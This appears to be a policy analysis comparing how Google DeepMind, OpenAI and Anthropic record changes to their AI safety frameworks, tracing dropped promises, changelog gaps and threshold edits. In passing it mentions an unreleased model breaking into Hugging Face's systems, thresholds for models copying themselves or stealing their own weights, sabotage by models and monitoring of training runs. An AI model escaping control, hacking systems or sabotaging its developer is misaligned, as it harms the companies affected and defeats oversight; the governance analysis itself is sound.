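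Google discloses changes to the framework better than changes to the Principles, mainly because it keeps the framework's old versions together. Its announcements of new versions, like its announcement of the revised Principles, describe what it added and tend to leave out what it removed. Google may not be trying to hide bad news. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. It deleted that warning in version 3.0, which appeared to make the framework firmer, and didn't announce that either. People who write launch posts may simply think of a launch as a list of new things. Either way, readers may miss removed promises, which are the changes they are least likely to notice on their own.

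In both version 1.0 and version 2.0, Google DeepMind describes the framework as enabling AI development "consistent with our AI Principles". Those Principles excluded weapons in May 2024 but no longer did from February 2025, a change that a redline of the framework wouldn't reveal. In the only entry under "Corrections and non-substantive changes" in version 2.0, dated March 21, 2025, Google DeepMind recorded that it had fixed an incorrect link to the AI Principles page.

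## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the gaps in its change log

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, ten weeks after Google DeepMind's version 2.0. Both companies summarized their revisions in blog posts, but OpenAI also put a changelog in the document itself. The changelog, Appendix A of *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has twelve entries, which OpenAI introduces as "key changes".

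OpenAI rewrote nearly all of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), so readers needed a changelog. Both versions are on OpenAI's servers, so anyone can check the log against them. Some entries are candid, but others understate what changed, and several promises that OpenAI weakened or dropped have no entry.

### What the log covers

Several entries in the change log describe additions, such as five criteria for deciding which risks to track and a report on the safeguards for each release. The entries about changed or dropped rules are more revealing.

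Among these changes, OpenAI is most candid about the one to how it checks its safeguards. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would test a model's dangerous abilities, add safeguards such as training it to refuse harmful requests, and run the same tests again. A model that had learned to refuse would score low the second time, even if a determined user could still trick it into helping. In the log, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach" and says it will instead assess each safeguard more thoroughly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, made the same criticism of the old method and welcomed the change.

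OpenAI also explained why it dropped persuasion, one of the four categories of risk it had tracked since 2023. Under the old framework, a model would have reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. According to the change log, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI gives its reason in the main text. It limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it judged that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria.

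The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping the persuasion category because persuasion could be very hard to reverse, since the people a model had won over might not want to stop it. AI Lab Watch thought that dropping the category seemed right. The measures OpenAI lists govern how models behave and what customers may do with them, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back. Neither the change log nor the main text spells out this practical loss.

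OpenAI gives a weaker reason in its log entry on safety drills. In 2023 it planned to rehearse its response to fast-moving emergencies, and recommended at least one drill a year. The drills were partly meant to test how the organization would cope with "the pressures of our business or our culture". In the log, OpenAI writes that it is deprioritizing drills in favor of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the safeguards to find weaknesses. But red-teaming doesn't show whether staff and executives act sensibly once a safeguard has failed, as a drill does. "Deprioritize" also understates the change, since the rest of version 2 doesn't mention drills.

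In another entry, OpenAI explains that it removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This seems inconsistent with the 2023 text, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI may have meant that this limit had never stopped a release, because it considered its models to date too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards. But a limit can matter before any model reaches it. The "sufficiently minimize" standard that replaced this limit appears in the log only in an entry that begins with "Clarify".

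Four of the twelve entries in the change log begin with "Clarify", which suggests that a rule is the same and only the explanation has improved. One of them reads "Clarify our focus on marginal risk". Marginal risk is the extra danger that a release adds when similar systems are already available. The entry also mentions "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a system with High or Critical abilities. In the main text, OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if the other company lacks comparable safeguards. The 2023 framework had no such provision, so the entry covers a new permission to lower safeguards.

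To use this permission, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to back this up. Someone who read only the change log could easily have missed the permission, but OpenAI said in its announcement that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

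Both reviewers liked the clause. Mowshowitz especially appreciated the promise of public acknowledgment and wanted OpenAI to name the other company too. A public acknowledgment would also help document changes, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards under this clause without editing the framework, and readers who only compared versions of the text would miss the change.

Another of these entries, "Clarify the governance process", covers a reduction in the board's role. Under the 2023 version, the company's leadership was to consult the board when appointing members of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews test results. The board was also to receive documentation "without needing to proactively ask". Version 2 contains neither provision, though a board committee can still review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions.

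### The promise to test fine-tuned models

The best-known gap in the log concerns how hard OpenAI tries to bring out a model's dangerous abilities in tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the company had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without including this in its list of changes.

| Text | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, December 2023 | It would test base models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". |
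| Framework, April 2025 | It would test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Its methods "should be tailored depending on the level of expected access", for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". |
| Changelog, April 2025 | It was providing more detail on its approach and would "consider a range of techniques". |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model and train it further. OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models, so under the new wording it could skip this kind of fine-tuning for most of its important releases.

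Suppose a model reaches the High threshold if it scores 70 on a biology test (the numbers here are invented). A version that never refuses scores 62, but after further training on laboratory protocols it scores 74. OpenAI promised in the 2023 text to test the version with further training, so it would have discovered that the model could reach High. Under the 2025 text, it could test only the version without that training and conclude that the model needed no special safeguards.

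The narrower promise can reasonably be defended because people who can use a model only through ChatGPT can't freely retrain it, so they couldn't create the danger reflected in the score of 74. Version 2 also covers a later decision to offer fine-tuning or release the weights, if that would make the earlier assessment outdated.

The weak point in this argument is theft, because a thief who copied the weights could fine-tune the model for as long as they liked. In 2023 OpenAI intended a model's score before safeguards to guide how tightly it secured the model, so it made sense to measure what a thief could get the model to do. In version 2 a High rating still triggers stricter security, but the tests behind the rating depend on the access OpenAI expects people to have, which presumably doesn't include access through theft.

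The release of weights is only an example in the text, so OpenAI may still fine-tune models for testing in other cases, but it no longer promises to. According to AI Lab Watch's review, OpenAI had already "ignored" the fine-tuning part of the old promise. If so, the edit made the text match what the company was already doing.

An accurate entry would have been short: "We used to promise tests on models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. We now tailor fine-tuning to the access we expect users to have." But it would have prompted readers to ask whether OpenAI had kept the old promise. OpenAI's PDF is still dated April 15, 2025, and its change log has no entry correcting the omission.

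### Other changes without an entry

Mowshowitz warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." Comparing the two texts confirms this, as the log has no entry for any of the following changes.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI tests a model | "Before, during, and after training", including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and at a chosen point during development if forecasts justify it |
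| Outside audits | Independent third parties will audit test results and safeguards | Outside evaluation if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and it is feasible |
| Unknown risks | A continual search for new categories of catastrophic risk | Periodic reviews of the listed categories, with no separate search |
| Regular reporting | A monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and board | No monthly report |
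| Proposals to change the framework | A written case, with evidence for and against | Review and recommendation by the advisory group |
| Critical threshold for biology | Includes enabling anyone at all to create a known threat | Omits this |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
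| Review of the framework | No fixed schedule | At least once a year |

Some of these changes tighten the rules. The yearly review is a new promise, and a model no longer has to be able to break into everything to reach the cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI left both out of the log although they reflect well on the company, which suggests that whoever compiled it was summarizing rather than carefully hiding bad news. Most of the unlisted changes still give OpenAI more freedom.

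OpenAI's change to its testing schedule resembles Google DeepMind's move from "every 3 months" to "regularly". OpenAI replaced a numerical threshold that outsiders could refer to, a doubling of effective compute, with its own forecasts.

The oddest omission from the change log is the change to the rule for amending the framework. Under the 2023 framework, staff who wanted to amend it had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence on both sides. If OpenAI followed this rule for version 2, somebody at the company wrote down the arguments for and against narrowing the fine-tuning promise. OpenAI didn't promise to publish these submissions, only to make them visible to its board and staff, with redactions where needed. A good explanation may therefore exist, but the public log doesn't include it.

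Mowshowitz also gives the example of autonomy, where OpenAI listed a reorganization in the log but not its effect. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached the Critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction, steal its own weights past current security, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. In version 2, OpenAI split this category up. Self-improvement still has thresholds, but Critical now requires a superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Mowshowitz considered all the old triggers well below a superhuman researcher.

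OpenAI moved a model's ability to replicate into its new "Research Categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. A box in the main text, about seven pages before the change log, explains this well. In the log, however, OpenAI writes that it will "introduce" these categories, so a reader would take them for additions and might not realize that some had lost their thresholds.

The reviewers disagreed about whether some of the unlisted changes were bad. Mowshowitz thought searching for unknown risks was essential, because a framework that covers only identified dangers will miss the rest. AI Lab Watch welcomed the removal of that search, saying the idea had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. It also called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had not kept the old commitment.

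AI Lab Watch gives few details to support these judgments. But if OpenAI dropped mainly the promises it wasn't keeping, its conduct may hardly have changed in April 2025, though outsiders could no longer point to a broken promise. A company in that position has more reason than usual to leave a change out of its log, because listing it would in effect mean admitting that it hadn't kept the promise.

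Both reviews praised parts of version 2. AI Lab Watch thought it had a more sensible structure and praised it for covering the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes while the company uses it internally. Mowshowitz liked the plan to start on safeguards before a model needed them, and welcomed the new biology and chemistry thresholds as stronger, although the "anyone at all" route to Critical had gone. Mowshowitz called the new deployment rule a "rather large retreat on the commitments", but conceded that it worked much like the old one. The overall verdict was still that version 2 was a step backward.

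### A rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI acknowledged a large gap in version 2, which described safeguards for models at the High threshold but not at the Critical threshold. Until it had specified Critical safeguards, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of any model that reached that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model did. In May 2026, when it published a separate document for legal requirements, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach.

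In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

On August 18, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "will evolve our Preparedness Framework" to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* used stronger words, reporting that OpenAI was already "in the process of rewriting" the document. Axios added that most of the framework dated back to 2023, which overlooks how much of it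 OpenAI had rewritten in April 2025.

Two weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm "for release under our Preparedness Framework". The post links to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had therefore reached the Critical level under the version it had expected to update first, and the post doesn't mention that expectation. OpenAI began releasing the model within days, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

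The framework still has no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check OpenAI's judgment that Astra was safe enough to release. OpenAI didn't break a promise by leaving this out, because it had written only that it "expected" to update the framework. Version 2 also doesn't specify where the company must set out its Critical safeguards, so the September post may meet that requirement.

One of the unlisted edits from 2025 may have helped decide Astra's classification, although Mowshowitz had described the cybersecurity thresholds that year as reworded but essentially unchanged. The edit replaced "all software projects", the 2023 wording, with "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's evidence included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which fits the new wording much better. Astra might have qualified as Critical under the old text anyway,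 because both versions also cover models that can plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone.

No version 3 seems to have appeared since. A November 10 copy of OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows nine posts from the previous five weeks, including an update to the Model Spec, but no new framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post about safeguards from training to deployment. The August announcement had described the revised framework as covering the same span.

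### Changes recorded in blog posts

For now, OpenAI's blog posts are the main public record of how its rules have changed. The August post is in some ways a better change record than Appendix A because it gives the old practice, the new one and the reason for the change. In it, OpenAI admits that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools such as web browsers or code. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also requires monitoring for evaluations with tools. After its finding of August 7, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

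A blog post describes what a company does at the time and doesn't clearly bind it afterward. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring currently uses 20% extra computing power, and that figure could fall next year without breaking any commitment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* nonetheless concluded that it was the only number anyone could hold OpenAI to. The 30-minute limit on alerts is a more useful number. If staff can't establish within that time that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Comparing versions of the framework wouldn't show whether OpenAI had quietly relaxed this rule, because the rule isn't in the framework.

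The Next Web also reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026. The 2023 framework made this team responsible for running the tests, writing the monthly reports and maintaining the framework. Version 2 doesn't mention the team, another change missing from the log. OpenAI could therefore dissolve the team without editing the framework or appearing to depart from it.

### What notice is worth without a draft

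OpenAI published version 2 and its announcement on the same day, right before it released a new model, o3, so critics had no chance to object while the old promises still applied. The August 2026 announcement improved on this by telling readers that the current text was provisional, so they could save a copy and start asking what would replace it. OpenAI also described in general terms what it wanted next, an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

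The August post gives readers too little to comment on because it contains no draft, no date and no list of the rules under review. Someone who cares about the promise to halt development, for example, can't tell whether OpenAI means to keep it, define it more precisely or drop it. A phrase such as "extends beyond" would fit any of these outcomes if the new text also added enough safeguards.

Announcing that a framework needs a broader replacement may even weaken the current rules a little, because readers can't be sure how seriously the company still takes each clause. Meanwhile, OpenAI made large decisions without the new text. On August 28 it restarted a major training run that it had paused, and in September it released Astra. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards first, and waiting for a finished document would have had serious drawbacks. But a framework for Critical models should govern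 decisions like these.

The quality of the final text will matter even more if its rules become mandatory. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the companies' frameworks, which are now voluntary. An auditor could do little to enforce a rule that exists only in a blog post or a standard that OpenAI has not yet written.

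The simplest remedy would be to publish a draft before changing the framework. If OpenAI had posted version 2 a month before it took effect, Adler and Mowshowitz could have pointed out the missing change log entries in time for the company to restore the old wording, or at least explain the new wording. OpenAI has written that it intends to "involve external organizations" as its approach develops, which could serve some of the same purpose. How much this helps will depend on whether those organizations see the actual wording and are free to tell the public what OpenAI plans to remove.

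## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: small changes with redlines and a rewrite without one

Anthropic keeps a fuller change record for its Responsible Scaling Policy than OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep for their frameworks. One web page links to every version and has a dated note on each update. The policy ends with a changelog, and most of the recent versions come with a redline. Anthropic handled its transparency hub much worse, removing the White House commitments without notice. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to log all further changes to the policy on the web page and in the policy's changelog.

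The table follows a copy of the page from November 13, 2026, which lists nothing after version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Redline linked? | Stated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Not needed | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | No | Lessons from the first year, including a need for more flexibility |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No | To clarify which capability thresholds require stronger safeguards |
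| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Yes | The threats in question don't warrant protection against certain insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No | Some safeguards only make sense, or are only possible, if other companies adopt them too |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Yes | Readers had found two passages unclear |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Yes | None, only a list of changes |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Yes | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
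| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Yes | The same phrase for one threshold, and separate reasons for some other changes |

Version 2.2 was the first with a redline, and every later version except 3.0 has had one. Anthropic dated its note on each update the day the version took effect, so the dates don't show whether it kept its earlier promise to publish changes before they took effect.

### Version 2.0: a long changelog with two gaps

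Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2024 all of its models were under ASL-2. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards once it could, for example, significantly help people who have basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic planned to define ASL-4 later.

The changelog for version 2.0, which Anthropic reprinted in version 2.2, has eleven headed items and gives reasons for most of them. In several, Anthropic openly loosens a rule. It changed a certain level of autonomous ability from a trigger for ASL-3 to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities would need ASL-3 safeguards. Another item's heading begins with "Clarified", like several entries in OpenAI's log, but in the text beneath it Anthropic plainly states that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against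 distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers.

On the web page, Anthropic also listed where it had fallen short of the old policy. Besides the evaluations that were three days late, it disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The tests in one area also hadn't been explicitly designed to provide the sixfold safety buffer described in the old policy. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer, so readers could see that Anthropic had relaxed a rule it had struggled to meet. AI Lab Watch accused OpenAI of something similar, but OpenAI's log didn't mention it.

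In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it had models at the level below. Critics say version 2.0 dropped this promise without listing the change, and none of the eleven items in that version's changelog mentions it. Anthropic disclosed the decision in the changelog for version 2.1, where it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

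On its web page, Anthropic calls the 2.1 changes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced, so readers of that page would still have missed that the old promise was gone. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, while the policy still left the details of the ASL-4 standards to "a future update". Under the 2023 promise, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had worked out enough of those details in time.

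The second omission seems more serious because it affects how binding the whole policy was. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. It put the new exception in a footnote and didn't mention it in the changelog. The exception became important sixteen months later, when people argued about whether Anthropic had ever really promised to pause.

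### Version 2.2: a footnote about insiders

The ASL-3 Security Standard sets out how Anthropic must protect a model's weights from theft. It covers theft by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, among others, but a footnote excludes some employees. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic rewrote the footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

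| | Anthropic, version 2.1 | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders it excludes | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Having standing access to "systems that process model weights", or being able to request temporary access |

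In the new footnote, "sophisticated" describes an employee's access, regardless of skill. Someone with no hacking experience counts as a sophisticated insider if they can request access to the relevant systems for an afternoon. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom can get access to these systems, and two of those 200 are highly skilled spies recruited by a foreign government. The old footnote would exclude the two spies, while the new one would exclude all 200 employees.

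On the web page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and correctly reported that it now excluded both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders. But neither the web page nor the changelog gives the policy's definition of "sophisticated", which determines how large the change is. A reader of the summary would probably assume it meant a few expert spies. The redline was valuable because it let readers find the definition without searching the whole policy.

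The day after Opus 4 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accused Anthropic on X of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic hadn't explained what counted as a system that processes model weights. If the phrase covered every employee who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might apply to a large share of the technical staff.

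Greenblatt also thought the exclusion could weaken protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. Under the standard, Anthropic still promised strong protection against such groups, but that protection would be hard to provide if the company didn't have to guard against misuse of the accounts with the most access.

Anthropic had defended the substance of the change in the changelog. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For models able to automate an entry-level researcher's job, it was more concerned about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal the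 weights.

Greenblatt disagreed. He argued that as models became more valuable, thieves would have more reason to steal them, and that a stolen copy could spread widely or help a less careful developer speed up its own research. He added that ASL-3 had to be adequate for every model below the ASL-4 threshold, including models much more capable than Opus 4.

Anthropic gave no reason for the timing. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security might not have met the old standard when it found that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, which would have put it out of compliance until it changed the footnote. Greenblatt also acknowledged innocent explanations, for example that Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. The public record shows what the rule was on each date but not what security Anthropic had in place, so it can't establish whether Anthropic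 was out of compliance.

The timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, because a company often understands a risk best just before it has to act on it, and an honest reassessment may then favor a lower standard. But the company also has the most to gain from lowering the standard at that point. Readers could have judged the change better if Anthropic had explained why it changed its mind that week, or had allowed a short period for public comment.

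Greenblatt still credited Anthropic for its updates page, which made the changes easy to see and explained them. Greenblatt also thought most other AI companies had worse safety policies. Anthropic had published the redline before the release, so "quietly" is fair only in that the company didn't draw attention to the page.

### Version 3.0: the end of the general commitment to pause

The earlier versions centered on what Anthropic called "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic split its rules into two lists. One contains what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following on its own.

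Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. Neither promise applies if even one competitor at that level is careless, which seems quite likely.

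In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals for the company's safety work. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

In the official post on the rewrite, Anthropic openly explains what had gone wrong. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, this would clearly signal to other companies and governments that they should act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low but nothing showed that it was high. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites, for example, a study by the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable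 state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic also explains that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to comply with on paper, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Readers can dispute each step of this reasoning.

Yet the post never mentions pausing. It describes the new policy as separating company plans from industry recommendations and adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Anthropic is more direct in the policy's introduction, where it acknowledges that the old policy committed it to keeping risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It argues that if one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace.

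Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave the clearest statement and published a longer account. GovAI quotes Karnofsky as calling the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". Karnofsky also described how much effort the ASL-3 protections had required and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

GovAI reports that others think the old promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests with the word "implied". The old text partly supports them. In version 2.2, Anthropic explicitly promised that if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. But Anthropic had never defined the safeguards for higher levels, so a promise to pause for them followed only from the general commitment. The footnote added in 2024 also let Anthropic lower its requirements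 if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

GovAI concludes, fairly, that the commitment had always been conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and failed to correct people who read it that way. Some of them therefore trusted the company less after the rewrite. More readers might have known about the broader exception if Anthropic had listed it in the 2024 changelog.

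GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought admitting constraints openly was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

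### Whether the explanation makes up for the missing redline

The two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the official post for a summary of the changes and the thinking behind them. In the same document, Anthropic promises to "record the differences from the prior draft" in the changelog, but this entry doesn't record any. The linked post gives only "some of the thinking behind the changes", so neither text contains a full list.

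Comparing version 3.0 with version 2.2 shows what readers could have missed.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Does the official post cover the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training if ASL-3 security isn't ready for a model that needs it | Delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on competitors | It explains why Anthropic won't commit alone, but doesn't mention pausing |
| Protect a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress against theft by states | The same protection as an industry recommendation | In general terms |
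| A threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's job, with a written case that the risks are acceptable | No such threshold | No |
| Thresholds that include radiological and nuclear weapons | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only | No |
| Ongoing assessment of cyberattack abilities | No mention | No |
| Full testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | It describes the reports, but not the end of the old schedule |
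| Notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 | No such promise | No |
| Exercises to prepare for emergencies, including a pause in training | No such promise | No |

GovAI found the first five of these. It could only guess that Anthropic now thought the risks from nuclear weapons and cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Cyberattacks had never been a full category in the policy, so dropping them was a smaller change than it looks. Still, OpenAI classed a model as Critical for cybersecurity about six months later, and readers might reasonably have wanted to know why Anthropic's policy no longer covered the subject.

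GovAI's comparison doesn't mention the last three rows, which shows how easily careful readers can miss deletions in a rewrite. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also stopped using a set rise in effective compute as a signal to test, and OpenAI also dropped its safety drills. Anthropic may still do all three things, but its policy no longer requires them.

The removal of the lower research threshold most needed an explanation, because Anthropic was already close to that threshold. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross it but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It had been open about the difficulty and had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served part of the purpose of the written case. The new Risk Reports may continue to do so. But someone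 who read the February 10 update and then the official post would not have learned that the rule no longer existed.

On the main issue, a full explanation makes up for the missing redline. A redline would have shown that Anthropic deleted the promise to pause, but not the argument about competitors, which readers needed to judge the decision. A redline of a complete rewrite would also have been hard to use.

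The explanation doesn't make up for the missing redline on the smaller promises, because an essay about the reasons for a rewrite tends to concentrate on a few large ones. A table listing each old commitment and what became of it would have worked better than either a redline or an essay. The entry on pausing could have been short: "We used to promise to pause if our safeguards weren't ready. We now promise to delay only if we are clearly ahead or if all our leading competitors have strong safeguards." Anthropic kept the old versions online, so outsiders could make such a table, but the company was much better placed to make a complete one.

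### Versions 3.1 to 3.3: what the summaries leave out

Five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic published version 3.1 with a redline. On the web page, it described two clarifications prompted by readers, "neither of which significantly change the substance". One made clear that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the rules don't require it. This may have reassured some critics, but it didn't restore the old commitment, because a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

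The other clarification reworded the threshold on AI doubling the rate of AI progress, but Anthropic admits in the changelog that the new definition involves "some substantive changes". It added a second way to reach the threshold, which is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also replaced the fixed baseline of 2018 to 2024 with the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Outsiders can try to measure past progress, but they can't easily check a company's estimate of how fast it would have moved without its own tools.

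The changelog also lists a third change, to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, which the web page leaves out. Even the changelog doesn't show whether this change tightens or loosens the policy. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each report. In version 3.1, Anthropic commits only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", so the commenters no longer have to be separate from the people who wrote the report. This loosens the policy only slightly, but the requirement was one of the few checks on reports that Anthropic writes about itself.

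Version 3.2 tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust on the choice of reviewers. The summary on the web page is accurate and complete enough that most readers wouldn't need the redline. Anthropic gave no reason for the change, though GovAI had complained in March that independent review would happen only under narrow conditions.

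The redline became important again with version 3.3. According to both the web page and the changelog, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model describes who might cause harm and how. The revision moved two parts of the threshold in opposite directions.

| | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Anthropic, current wording |
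|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams | Replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist |
| How bad the result could be | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model now has to contribute more to reach the threshold, but the weapon it helps to make can be less destructive, so the threshold is higher for some models and lower for others. A model that gave experts significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't stand in for a leading specialist, would have crossed only the old threshold. One that could stand in for the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would cross only the new one. Anthropic's phrase could describe either edit, or both.

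Between versions 3.1 and 3.4, Anthropic also narrowed the set of unreleased models that its Risk Reports must cover. In version 3.1, an internal model could qualify because of any of the dangers in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, only risks from misaligned AI or automated research count. A plausible reason is that the public can't use an unreleased model to make weapons, though a thief could. In the closest changelog entry, Anthropic wrote only that version 3.3 "refines our approach to off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models".

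### Version 3.4: whether the research threshold rose or fell

In July 2026, Anthropic revised the research threshold again. On the web page, Anthropic explained, as it had for biology in May, that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether the threshold rose or fell. The changelogs for versions 3.2 and 3.3 don't mention the research threshold, so the natural comparison is with the wording in version 3.1.

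| Condition | Anthropic, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
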